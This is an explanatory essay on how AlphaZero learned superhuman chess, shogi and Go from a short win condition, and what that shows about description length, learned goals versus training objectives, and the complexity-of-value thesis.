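# Simple win conditions and superhuman game play: what they show about short objectives

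## The question and the ideas it rests on

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Its win condition, the rule that settles who has won, fits on one line: the player with the higher score at the end of the game wins. Centuries of play have not exhausted the ways to get that higher score. In 2017 researchers at the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with each game scored only as won, drawn or lost. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported superhuman play in all three games. People cite programs of this kind in broader arguments about how much can come out of a one-line objective, and about whether a system trained on such an objective ends up wanting what the objective rewards.

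The one-line win condition depends on a few other rules that define the score. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor give the complete rules in ten short statements. The ninth defines a player's score as the number of board points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that only her stones enclose. The tenth is the win condition. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used this scoring to train AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, because human scoring conventions leave the result undefined when a game stops before the borders are settled.

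The ten statements have many consequences that none of them mentions. For example, Go players learn early that a group of stones is safe from capture if it has two "eyes", which are separate empty points that the group surrounds. The word "eye" does not appear in the rules, but the group's safety follows from two of them. Stones stay on the board as long as their group touches an empty point, and a player who places a stone first removes enemy groups that touch none, then her own. If an attacker plays into one eye, the group stays because it still touches the other, and her stone is removed because it touches no empty point. To capture the group, she would have to fill both eyes at once, but she can place only one stone per turn.

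Human players have been working out consequences like this one for a very long time, and they still haven't found them all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of this knowledge within days and later favored corner sequences that nobody had known. Even the value of moving first has been hard to determine. Black has that advantage, and White now gets extra points to make up for it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, note that players saw no need for these points until the twentieth century, and that the number has since varied between 2.5 and 8. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, calls Go simple, elegant and "mind-bogglingly complex".

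### The basic terms

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the method behind AlphaZero as learning what to do to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Nobody tells the learner which action was right, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to more reward.

Their example is tic-tac-toe. The learner plays X and keeps a table with one number for each position, an estimate of its chance of winning from there. Positions with three Xs in a row get 1, lost positions and full boards get 0, and everything else starts at 0.5. On most turns the learner moves to the position with the highest number, and now and then it tries another move at random. After each of its non-random moves it shifts the number of the earlier position, V(S<sub>t</sub>), a little towards the number of the later one:

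V(S<sub>t</sub>) ← V(S<sub>t</sub>) + α [V(S<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(S<sub>t</sub>)]

Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, a position valued at 0.5 that leads to a won position rises to 0.55. Over many games, the results affect the values of earlier and earlier positions, back to the first move. Sutton and Barto add that if α shrinks in the right way, the table converges on the true chances of winning against any fixed opponent, and the moves become the best possible against that opponent.

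A policy is a rule, learned or programmed, that gives a move for each position. "Go to the position with the highest number in the table" is a policy. "Take the first empty square, reading from the top left" is also a policy, though a bad one.

The objective is the rule by which training scores outcomes, and the reward is the number the learner receives under that rule. In chess the objective is "win the game" and the usual rewards are +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The choice of numbers changes which risks the learner should take. In the tic-tac-toe example a draw brings no more reward than a loss, so a learner heading for a draw should take any gamble that offers some chance of a win. Under the chess rewards it should gamble only if a win is more likely than a loss. The objective is kept short deliberately. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning,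 because a program that was also rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game.

In self-play, a program plays games against itself and learns from the results. Sutton and Barto leave the reader to work out what would happen if both sides of the tic-tac-toe game learned this way. One difference is that the opponent would keep changing. A trap that works in the hundredth game may fail in the thousandth because the other side has learned to avoid it, and two sides that both learn to play well will only draw.

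Comparing an objective with the play it leads to requires a measure of "short" and "complex". The usual one is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length because the program needs only an instruction to print zeros and the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits, or bits. A record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the record itself, because there is usually no better method than printing the whole list. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, give this result for strings in general. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can shrink by more than ten bits.

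How something looks is a poor guide to how long a description it needs. The digits of pi show no visible pattern, but *Randomness* points out that a short program can print them forever.

### Why anyone asks

The question is interesting partly because of the complexity-of-value thesis, which holds that human values have no short description. The standard statement of the thesis is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article last revised in 2016 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and others. *Complexity of value* argues that someone who had to write down an AI's preferences once and for all, with no provision for it to learn more from humans afterwards, would have to write a great deal, and that anything brief would lead to bad results. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their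 own sake. The list includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and dozens of others, which do not seem to reduce to one another.

The thesis contains several claims, and a reader could accept some of them without the rest. One is that values consist of many independent facts. Another is that no elegant principle generates those facts, though Jeremy Bentham hoped pleasure would. A third claim, fragility, is that a description with a small part missing may lose nearly all of the value. An AI that had 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might produce everything in a good life except a conscious being to live it. Yudkowsky and his co-editors grant that nobody can be certain of the thesis without first settling what makes a value judgement correct. They also set aside one kind of short description, a small program that could perhaps pick out human values by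 re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. It would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would do unacceptable harm to the minds it created and discarded.

The thesis is that no one-line objective can capture everything that people want from an AI. Go is an awkward case for it, because a one-line objective was enough to train play that no human can match.

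Interest in the question also comes from natural selection. Biologists describe what selection favours in terms of inclusive fitness, which William Hamilton introduced in 1964. An organism's inclusive fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations, counting its effect on relatives weighted by relatedness. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sister raise three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the three chicks count for 1.5 against a loss of 1, and selection favours the helping. This criterion is about as short as a win condition. Over billions of years, selection by it produced beehives, eyes and human beings, who mostly care about the things on Frankena's list and hardly at all about their inclusive fitness. Evolution therefore resembles Go in that a short criterion had rich results, but it is quite unlike the usual picture of a Go program,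 in which the program pursues the criterion it was trained on.

### The argument in steps

People who cite AlphaZero seldom spell out the whole argument. It is easier to test in numbered steps:

1. The win condition is short.
2. The play is complex.
3. The play is optimal or close to it.
4. The short objective produced the play reliably.
5. So a short objective can reliably produce complex optimal behaviour.

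Some people then take a further step:

6. Training on the objective gave the system that objective as its own goal.

Step 1 is the safest, because the text is only ten statements long even with all the rules of Go included. Step 2 depends on what "complex" means, because play could look bewildering yet have a short description, like the digits of pi. Step 3 requires more than beating every human, since humans may be far from the best possible play. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen treat the distance between today's Go programs and perfect play as an open question. In step 4, "reliably" requires more than one success, and "produced" attributes to the objective a result that also depends on the learning method and a great deal of computing.

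Step 5 is only the claim that a short objective *can* do this, so one solid case would be enough to support it. It does not imply that short objectives usually do this, or that they would do so outside games.

### Behaviour and motivation

Step 5 is about a system's behaviour, meaning which moves it makes and how good they are. Step 6 is about its motivation, meaning what the system itself pursues, if anything. Such an aim is a learned goal, and it may not match the objective that trained the system. Step 6 does not follow from step 5, as tic-tac-toe shows. Someone could print a perfect policy for the game on a sheet of paper, with one move for each position, and a person who followed it would never lose. Trial and selection could have produced the sheet. One could start with random sheets, play many games with each, keep the ones with the best results, vary them a little and repeat. Sutton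 and Barto describe evolutionary methods that search for policies in this way. The sheet would be a simple example of optimal, though not complex, behaviour from a short objective, but nobody would suppose that the paper wanted to win.

Among people, too, the same moves can come from different motives. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen distinguish the "player", who enjoys competition and wants to win, from the "scholar", who enjoys the content of the game and the learning, though they allow that every real person is a mixture. The two might play identical games, however strong, and then their moves would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, one would have to change the situation, for instance by offering each of them secret help from a computer in an online match. Somebody who cares only about the result has a reason to accept, but somebody who plays for the pleasure of working out the moves does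 not.

Step 6 is harder than the field's vocabulary makes it look. Sutton and Barto write that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals, and they propose a "reward hypothesis", on which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. In this sense, any system that learns from a reward for winning has winning as its goal by definition. But "goal" here describes the task the designer has set. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent, in its environment, because it defines the task. Whether anything inside the trained system represents winning and steers its choices is a factual question that a definition cannot answer.

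The question matters in practice because step 5 covers only situations like those the system trained in, while someone who accepts step 6 can also make predictions about other situations. A system with winning as its own goal would presumably pursue it by other means if they became available, while a system that merely maps positions to good moves would keep mapping positions to moves.

People draw opposite conclusions from the same games. In an online exchange in 2010, years before AlphaZero, one commenter offered winning at Go as an example of a simple goal that leads to an explosion of complexity. On that view, the richness of human life is not evidence that anything complicated lies behind it. A defender of the complexity-of-value thesis can accept this account of Go and find it alarming. If a one-line win condition is enough to train superhuman skill, then a system can be highly skilled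 at meeting a criterion that leaves out everything on Frankena's list. Arbital gives a version of this worry, in which finding out facts has a simple core, so a system that gets good at it on some problems will tend to be good at it on others. According to the thesis, values have no such core, so right answers to a few moral problems are little evidence that the system will get the next one right.

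People disagree about step 6 too. Those who accept it can hope to give a system a goal by training on that goal, but they have to worry about whatever the written objective leaves out. Others reject it, perhaps with humans and their inclusive fitness in mind, and have to worry about trained systems that pursue something nobody wrote down.

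## What AlphaZero was given and how it learned

Step 1 of the argument, that the win condition is short, would prove little if DeepMind had also told AlphaZero how to play well. Chess programmers had always given their programs that kind of help. Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship and later became AlphaZero's opponent, scored positions by adding up hand-made features such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. AlphaZero had no such features. It also had none of the other aids that Silver and colleagues list for Stockfish in their 2017 preprint on AlphaZero: a book of opening moves, a table of the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer, and many rules about which lines of play deserve a deeper look.

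DeepMind had removed human help from its programs in stages. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Plaat recalls that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, but its training still exploited some special features of Go. AlphaZero's training did not use those features, and DeepMind trained a separate copy for each of the three games.

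### The network and the search

AlphaZero's neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. It takes a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f<sub>θ</sub>(s)

Here θ stands for all the weights. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. People call the part that produces p the policy network and the part that produces v the value network, although the two share most of their weights.

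AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move instead of just playing the move with the highest probability. During training, each search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves through positions already examined in the search until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the resulting v to the running total of every move along the line, reversing the sign at every other step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If the line reaches the end of a game, the program uses the actual result instead of v.

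At each step of a simulation, the program has to choose which move to follow. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, write out the rule, which is to take the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, ΣN is the sum of N over all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The Q term favours moves that have led to good results. The other term favours moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

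Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1. The policy network gives the first move a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. After 15 simulations, the first move has had 10 visits with an average result of 0.1, and the second has had 5 visits with an average of 0.4. The square root of 15 is about 3.87, so the two values are:

- First move: 0.1 + 0.7 × 3.87 / 11 ≈ 0.35
- Second move: 0.4 + 0.3 × 3.87 / 6 ≈ 0.59

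The next simulation therefore explores the second move, even though the policy network gave the first a higher probability. If the averages stayed the same, the second move would get the next 19 simulations before the first got another. A move with no visits has no average yet, so the programmer must choose a starting value for Q, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains.

When the simulations are over, AlphaZero turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. If the search in the example stopped after those 19 simulations, the counts would be 10 and 24, and π would be 0.29 for the first move and 0.71 for the second, almost exactly the reverse of the network's probabilities. In training games, AlphaZero picks its move at random according to π, which adds some variety. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits.

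Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose the move with the best evaluation for itself, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the result of the search. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest that this may be why a neural network worked so well in AlphaZero, when earlier chess programs with neural networks could not compete with programs that used fast hand-made formulas.

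### From a finished game to a better network

AlphaZero plays both sides of each training game in this way, with a new search for every move. At the end, the rules determine the reward z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The program stores every position with its search probabilities π and the final z, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. All of the loser's positions get −1, even if the loser had played well up to then, but these errors average out over millions of games.

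Training then adjusts the weights to reduce an error, or loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the real result and the predicted one. When the value network predicts 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player wins and 1.44 if the player loses. Over many games, predicting the average result gives the lowest error. For a position from which the player wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, that average is 0.4.

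The middle term, −π·log p, measures how far the policy network's probabilities are from the search's. In the example above, with p at 0.7 and 0.3 and π at 0.29 and 0.71, it is about 0.96, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.60 when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant unrelated to the c in the search. It discourages extreme weights and has nothing to do with the game.

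The result z appears only in the term for the value network. The policy network is trained to copy the search, so winning affects it only indirectly. Results improve the value network's predictions, better predictions lead later searches to visit better moves, and the policy network then learns to suggest those moves without a search. The next search starts from these improved suggestions and can look further down the promising lines. This matters for step 6 and complicates the common description of AlphaZero as a system that got a reward for good moves, because the policy network was never trained directly on winning.

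At the start, v is meaningless and the moves are random. The only reliable information comes from finished games and from simulations that reach a checkmate or another final position. Learning therefore works backwards from the end of the game, as it did with the tic-tac-toe table.

AlphaGo Zero used almost the same loop. It predicted the chance of winning, which was enough because Go games do not normally end in draws. AlphaZero predicts the average result so that it can account for draws. AlphaGo Zero also rotated and reflected each board to get eight training examples from one. Go's symmetry allows this, but the rules of chess and shogi do not. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced that network only when a newer one beat it in at least 55% of games. AlphaZero keeps a single network and updates it continually.

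### What else DeepMind supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge about each game that they built into AlphaZero. That list and the rest of their description form a fairly complete inventory of what the system was given.

| Supplied | Details | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | +1, 0 or −1 at the end of a game | Objective |
| Draw rules | Repeated positions in chess and shogi; 50 moves without progress in chess | Objective |
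| Length limit | Overlong games of chess and shogi count as draws; overlong games of Go stop and get a score | Objective |
| Go scoring | Tromp and Taylor's rules | Objective |
| Rules simulator | Which moves are legal, what position each one leads to, and whether the game is over | Environment; the learner also uses it in its search |
| Board encoding | For chess, 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers | Learner |
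| Move encoding | For chess, 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal ones ruled out | Learner |
| Network design | Layers that match the grid of the board | Learner |
| Search | The selection rule, its constants and 800 simulations per move | Learner |
| Exploration noise | Random changes to the move probabilities at the start of each search | Learner |
| Training settings | 700,000 steps, with smaller adjustments to the weights in later stages | Learner |
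| Computing power | Thousands of specialised chips | Learner |

The length limit is the only part of the objective that does not come from the rules of the games. It makes the objective slightly different from "win the game", because a player who could force checkmate only after the limit would get a draw. That could matter in a few very long endgames, but the limit adds only a line to the objective.

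The rules simulator is a substantial advantage because it lets AlphaZero look ahead without ever being wrong about what a move will do, which is rarely possible outside games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn a substitute for it. Neither the simulator nor the board encoding contains advice about which moves are good. For chess, the encoding consists of the eight most recent positions, each with one grid for every type of piece on each side and two for repetitions, plus seven grids for facts such as castling rights. It distinguishes a queen from a pawn without giving the queen a higher value.

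AlphaZero used a convolutional network for chess, shogi and Go. This kind of network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole board, which suits Go well because capture works the same way everywhere. It suits chess less well, because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver and colleagues adjusted the exploration noise, which makes the search try moves to which the policy network assigns low probability, for the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also tried replacing the move encoding with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, which slowed training slightly but gave an almost identical final result.

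Step 1 still holds after this inventory. The items that belong to the objective would fit on about a page, and nothing else in the table indicates which moves are good. But being given only the rules is quite different from being given only the win condition, and the difference affects step 4, the claim that the short objective produced the play. Earlier programs with much the same objective did far worse. Silver and colleagues describe NeuroChess, a program from the 1990s that learned to predict the final result of a chess game from 175 hand-made features. It won 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary chess program of the time. Giraffe, which learned by self-play in 2015, reached about the level of an international master, still well below the best programs. AlphaZero had the same win condition as these programs but a different learner and a different amount of computing power.

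*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the full paper that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018, reports that DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the training games and 16 newer TPUs to train the networks. The preprint reported 64 of the newer chips. Both papers give training times of nine hours for chess and twelve for shogi, but for Go the preprint gives 34 hours and the full paper gives 13 days.

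### The matches against Stockfish

In chess, AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, on 44 million games against itself. In test games at one second per move, it passed Stockfish after about 300,000 steps, which took four hours. That famous figure reflects the number of chips more than how quickly chess can be learned. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games played in those four hours.

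The preprint reported a 100-game match between the fully trained AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, with one minute for each move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It played White in all but three of its wins. It also beat Elmo, the leading shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

Chess players were impressed, but some doubted that the match had been fair. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of the original authors of Stockfish, who thought the result not very meaningful in itself. He objected that:

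- a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, though its developers had put a lot of work into spending extra time at critical moments;
- the version was a year old;
- it ran with far more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and with too little memory for that number of threads;
- the two programs ran on such different hardware that the match compared "apples to orangutans".

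Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He called the four-hour training figure "highly misleading" because of the hardware used, but he had no doubt that AlphaZero could have played even better with more work.

The 2018 paper answered most of these objections with a 1,000-game match. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship. Stockfish also had a set of endgame tables and 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions, up from one (Pete, 2018, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*). AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, but AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, although the book helped Stockfish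 win more games.

Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero's network needs them or something similar, so the two programs could not run on equal hardware. DeepMind instead cut AlphaZero's thinking time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Pete reports that Stockfish won only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine.

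The 2018 paper also has some evidence on whether "reliably" in step 4 is justified. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starts and got similar performance each time. In chess it discovered the most popular human openings and played them often during training, but in shogi it often chose one of the two most common openings and rarely the other. In several chess games it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage, which fits with its never having been told what the pieces were worth.

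The method also worked outside DeepMind. In 2018, the open-source project Leela Chess Zero began training a program like AlphaZero on a large network of volunteers' ordinary computers, as Romstad had speculated might be possible. Pete notes that both programs learned, apparently independently, to cramp their opponents with a lone advanced pawn. A second team's success is better evidence that the method is reliable than repeated runs in one laboratory, but it still concerns one family of learning methods and a game with exact rules.

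### How the strongest programs learn now

AlphaZero would probably lose badly to any recent version of Stockfish. Its 2018 score against Stockfish 8 corresponds to a lead of about 50 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. By 2021, according to Stockfish's developers, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points ahead of Stockfish 7, a top program of 2016. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. The conditions differed, so these figures can't be compared exactly.

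Stockfish has kept its alpha-beta search but replaced the hand-made formula with a small neural network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the first such network learned from the evaluations that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. It was therefore trained on another program's evaluations, whereas AlphaZero's value network was trained on game results. Later networks used data from Leela Chess Zero. In *The importance of open data* (2021), the Leela project welcomed Stockfish's use of its training data, and Stockfish 14 learned from billions of positions evaluated by Leela, mixed with billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. The developers used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data for Stockfish 18 and hundreds of billions for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, all of the latter evaluated by a strong Leela network.

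Stockfish's training software can also mix in the results of games. In *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation* (2023), a chess programming forum thread, one participant had second-hand information that Stockfish was then using only the evaluations. Either way, winning shapes Stockfish indirectly, because Leela's evaluations come from a network that learned from the results of self-play, and Stockfish's developers test their changes by having versions of the program play each other.

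This mixture has been very successful. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship's knockout cups in June 2025 and January 2026, with Leela Chess Zero as runner-up both times. So the leading chess program is no longer one that learned only from wins, draws and losses, although it depends heavily on a program that started that way.

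Leela Chess Zero no longer uses AlphaZero's objective alone. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) announced a third network output, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. One purpose was to stop the program from shuffling its pieces around in winning positions. AlphaZero's objective rewards a win in 200 moves exactly as much as a win in 20, so it does not favor faster wins. People who watch chess care how long a win takes, and the developers had to add that preference to the program.

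Leela's developers also correct the results of training games using a database of solved endings. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes a tool that looks up endgame positions in the database. If the database covers a position, the tool replaces the game's result with the result of best play from there and carries the correction back to earlier moves. If a player reached a won ending and then blundered into a draw, AlphaZero's training would have recorded a draw, but Leela's can record a win. The training target is still a win, draw or loss, but it now includes knowledge from outside self-play.

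The open-source Go program KataGo learns from self-play without any human games, and it too has extra training targets: who will own each point of the board at the end, and the winning margin. Ownership gives the network 361 values to learn from in each game, compared with one from the result. In 2019 KataGo needed only about a fifth as much self-play computation to reach the same level as Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. The ownership and score targets account for only part of this reduction, because KataGo included other improvements as well.

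All three programs therefore use some target beyond the result of the game, though this does not show that they need one. Boeckx and Neyt tested this on Othello, a smaller board game, by adding advice to AlphaZero based on seven features of good play, such as holding the corners. They counted how many rounds of training each version took to win 75% of its games against the Othello program Edax at a superhuman setting. Using the advice to guide the search made training slightly slower. Having the network predict the advice as an extra output helped a little, but not always. Only the version that did both consistently did better than the plain version, and its lead shrank as the number of simulations per move increased. Boeckx and Neyt think this is because a deeper search can find good strategies without the advice.

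## How much information there is in the objective and in the play

People disagreed about step 2 of the argument, that the play is complex, years before AlphaZero existed. In the 2010 online exchange about complexity of value, the commenter who brought up Go was objecting to the habit of assuming that a complicated outcome must come from complicated values. The commenter was referring to the complexity of Go-playing programs.

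Others replied that this confused looking complex with being complex in the technical sense. Their example was the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that looks endlessly intricate but, like the digits of pi, has a tiny description length. One critic argued more generally that if there are finitely many possible outcomes and a simple rule for scoring them, a short program can go through them all and output the best. The best outcome therefore can't need a much longer description than the set of outcomes and the scoring rule.

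Another critic argued that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. The critic had first claimed that no simple problem has a complex solution at all, because any statement of a problem also specifies its solution. Someone objected that "find a root of y = sin(x)" is a simple problem with many complex solutions, since the sine function is zero at every whole multiple of pi and the multiplier could be a number with a million patternless digits. The four-colour theorem came up as a possible counterexample to the weaker claim, because it takes one sentence to state and the known proofs are very long. The reply was that a short program could go through all possible proofs until it found one that worked.

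The critics granted that "simple" in this sense did not mean easy to do. The defender of the Go example added that knowing a short description exists hardly helps anyone build what it describes.

### A short program for perfect play

The critics' argument works for Go. A finished game has a value of +1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn would be next. For any other position s, the value is

V(s) = the largest value of −V(s′), over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach

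The minus sign switches between the two players' points of view, as in AlphaZero's search. A program can work out V(s) by following every continuation to the end of the game and calculating backwards. It plays a move that leads to the highest value, and if several moves tie, it takes the first one in some fixed order. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a paper on perfect play in smaller games, breaks ties in Connect Four by preferring the column nearest the centre and then the one further left.

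The method works only if every game ends. Tromp and Taylor's rules guarantee this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position. Because earlier positions affect which moves are legal, the program needs the whole game so far as input. In chess, the draw rules that DeepMind gave AlphaZero keep games finite.

The program consists of the rules, including the win condition, and a search procedure that is the same for every game of this kind. With K for description length, this gives

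K(perfect policy) ≤ K(rules and win condition) + c

where c is the length of the search procedure and its tie-break. It is a case of a general inequality that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state for any object x and any computable transformation f: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Computation can't produce an object with a much longer description than the input and the program together.

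A programmer could probably write the rules of Go and an exhaustive search for the best move in a few kilobytes. A table with the perfect move for every position would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, but it would contain no more information than that program, which could generate the table given enough time and memory.

The exact value of c depends on the programming language. But anyone can write a translator that runs programs from one language in another, and putting it at the front of a program adds only the translator's length. Description lengths in the two languages therefore differ by at most that length, whatever the object is. Somebody could invent a language in which a single character meant "play Go perfectly", but the translator from that language into Python would have to contain a perfect Go program. The choice of language may affect whether the rules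 of Go take 2,000 bytes or 4,000, but it makes no practical difference when comparing a few kilobytes with that enormous table.

The bound applies to a perfect policy with a simple tie-break, and other perfect policies can have very long descriptions. Suppose a game has a million positions in which two moves are equally good. It then has at least 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> perfect policies, and nearly all of them take about a million bits or more to describe, for the same reason that most records of a million coin flips do. These policies play no better than the one with the simple tie-break, because the extra bits only record arbitrary choices.

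Beating one particular opponent can take much less information than perfect play. Suppose a chess program always makes the same reply in the same position, and some sequence of 60 moves beats it. A player could then win by reading the moves off a list. With about 35 legal moves per turn, the list takes about 308 bits, or 39 bytes. Epstein (2024), in *Game Derandomization*, proves a general result of this kind. If a player who chooses moves at random beats an opponent with probability p, some deterministic player also beats that opponent. Its description is only about log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits longer than the random player's, apart from a term that is negligible except in exotic cases. If random moves win one game in a million, about 20 extra bits are enough.

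Nobody could prove that some other piece of play needs a description longer than a certain low limit. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L such that no proof in the system can establish that a particular string has a description length above L. They add that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. The theorem holds even though nearly all long strings have description lengths above L.

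### The bound on a trained network

AlphaZero isn't known to play perfectly, so the information in its play needs a separate bound. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a version whose network had 20 main layers. The network's size implies more than 20 million weights, which would fill tens of megabytes. But the weights are the output of a program, so someone with the training code, the rules and the same random numbers could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights.

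The random numbers add very little. Training uses them for the starting weights, the exploration noise and the choice of moves, and computers normally produce them with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. Finzi and colleagues describe a common generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes the general point that a deterministic system contains no true randomness at all, only pseudorandomness. So

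K(weights) ≤ K(training code) + K(rules and win condition) + length of the seed + c

A seed may be as short as 64 bits. The training is very unlikely to have needed true randomness. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a sorting program. If it ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom numbers than with real coin flips, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, and a good generator passes every efficient test. Similarly, if AlphaZero's training worked with coin flips but failed with the generator, the training would be such a test. No one has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on their existence.

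A large training run also varies in ways that no random seed controls. With thousands of chips working in parallel, small differences in timing can change which games reach the network first. A description of the exact final weights would have to include the effects of these differences, but that information would mostly identify one network among many that are about equally strong. Silver and colleagues got similar performance from every run, and McGrath and colleagues found that knowledge of chess developed in much the same way in two separate runs.

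The bound depends on AlphaZero having learned only from self-play. A description of the original AlphaGo's weights might have to include the human games it learned from. One participant in the 2010 exchange similarly said that an exact description of a civilisation that had spread across a galaxy would be very long, but that the information would have come from the galaxy. AlphaZero had no such outside source, because its games start from a fixed position and it plays only against itself.

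It seems odd that a network can play better chess than any human yet contain almost no information beyond a short program and a seed. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a problem for the standard theory. They trace it to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already settle every question about chess. For an observer with limited computing power, the AlphaZero algorithm is very different from the network it produces after thousands of chip-hours.

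### Other meanings of "complex"

The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce it. The program has to be near-shortest because a longer one could store the object and print it quickly. A million zeros have little depth, because a short program prints them almost at once. A million coin flips also have little depth, because the near-shortest program is just the list with an instruction to print it. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a long time.

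Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Describing either exactly takes many bits. The gas is shallow because the process that made it favoured no particular arrangement of molecules, and a similar gas is easy to make. The condor's DNA is deep because millions of years of evolution separated it from a vast number of failed bird designs. Szabo warns that depth measures the work needed to make something, and that things that take a lot of work are not always valuable.

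AlphaZero's weights appear to be deep. The only known short description of them is the training program, and running it for chess means playing 44 million games. Perfect play in Go appears to be far deeper. I can't be certain of either, since someone might find a short program that produces the same result quickly.

Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Every doubling of the time adds one bit, so a search of 10<sup>170</sup> steps would add only 565 bits. A stricter measure is the length of the shortest program that chooses its move within a deadline, say a minute. The full search can't finish in that time, so a program may have to store a great deal of knowledge about the game instead. Go is plausibly very complex by this measure. AlphaZero's tens of megabytes are enough for superhuman play, but nobody knows how small such a program could be.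 Epstein, who extended the result on winning players to players with a time limit, could find no earlier work on time-limited description length for game players.

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure, epiplexity, to separate structure that a limited observer can learn from noise that it can't. Among all the models of some data that run within a time limit, one gives the shortest total length for the model plus the data encoded with its help. Epiplexity is the length of that model. They estimate it from how a neural network's prediction error falls during training.

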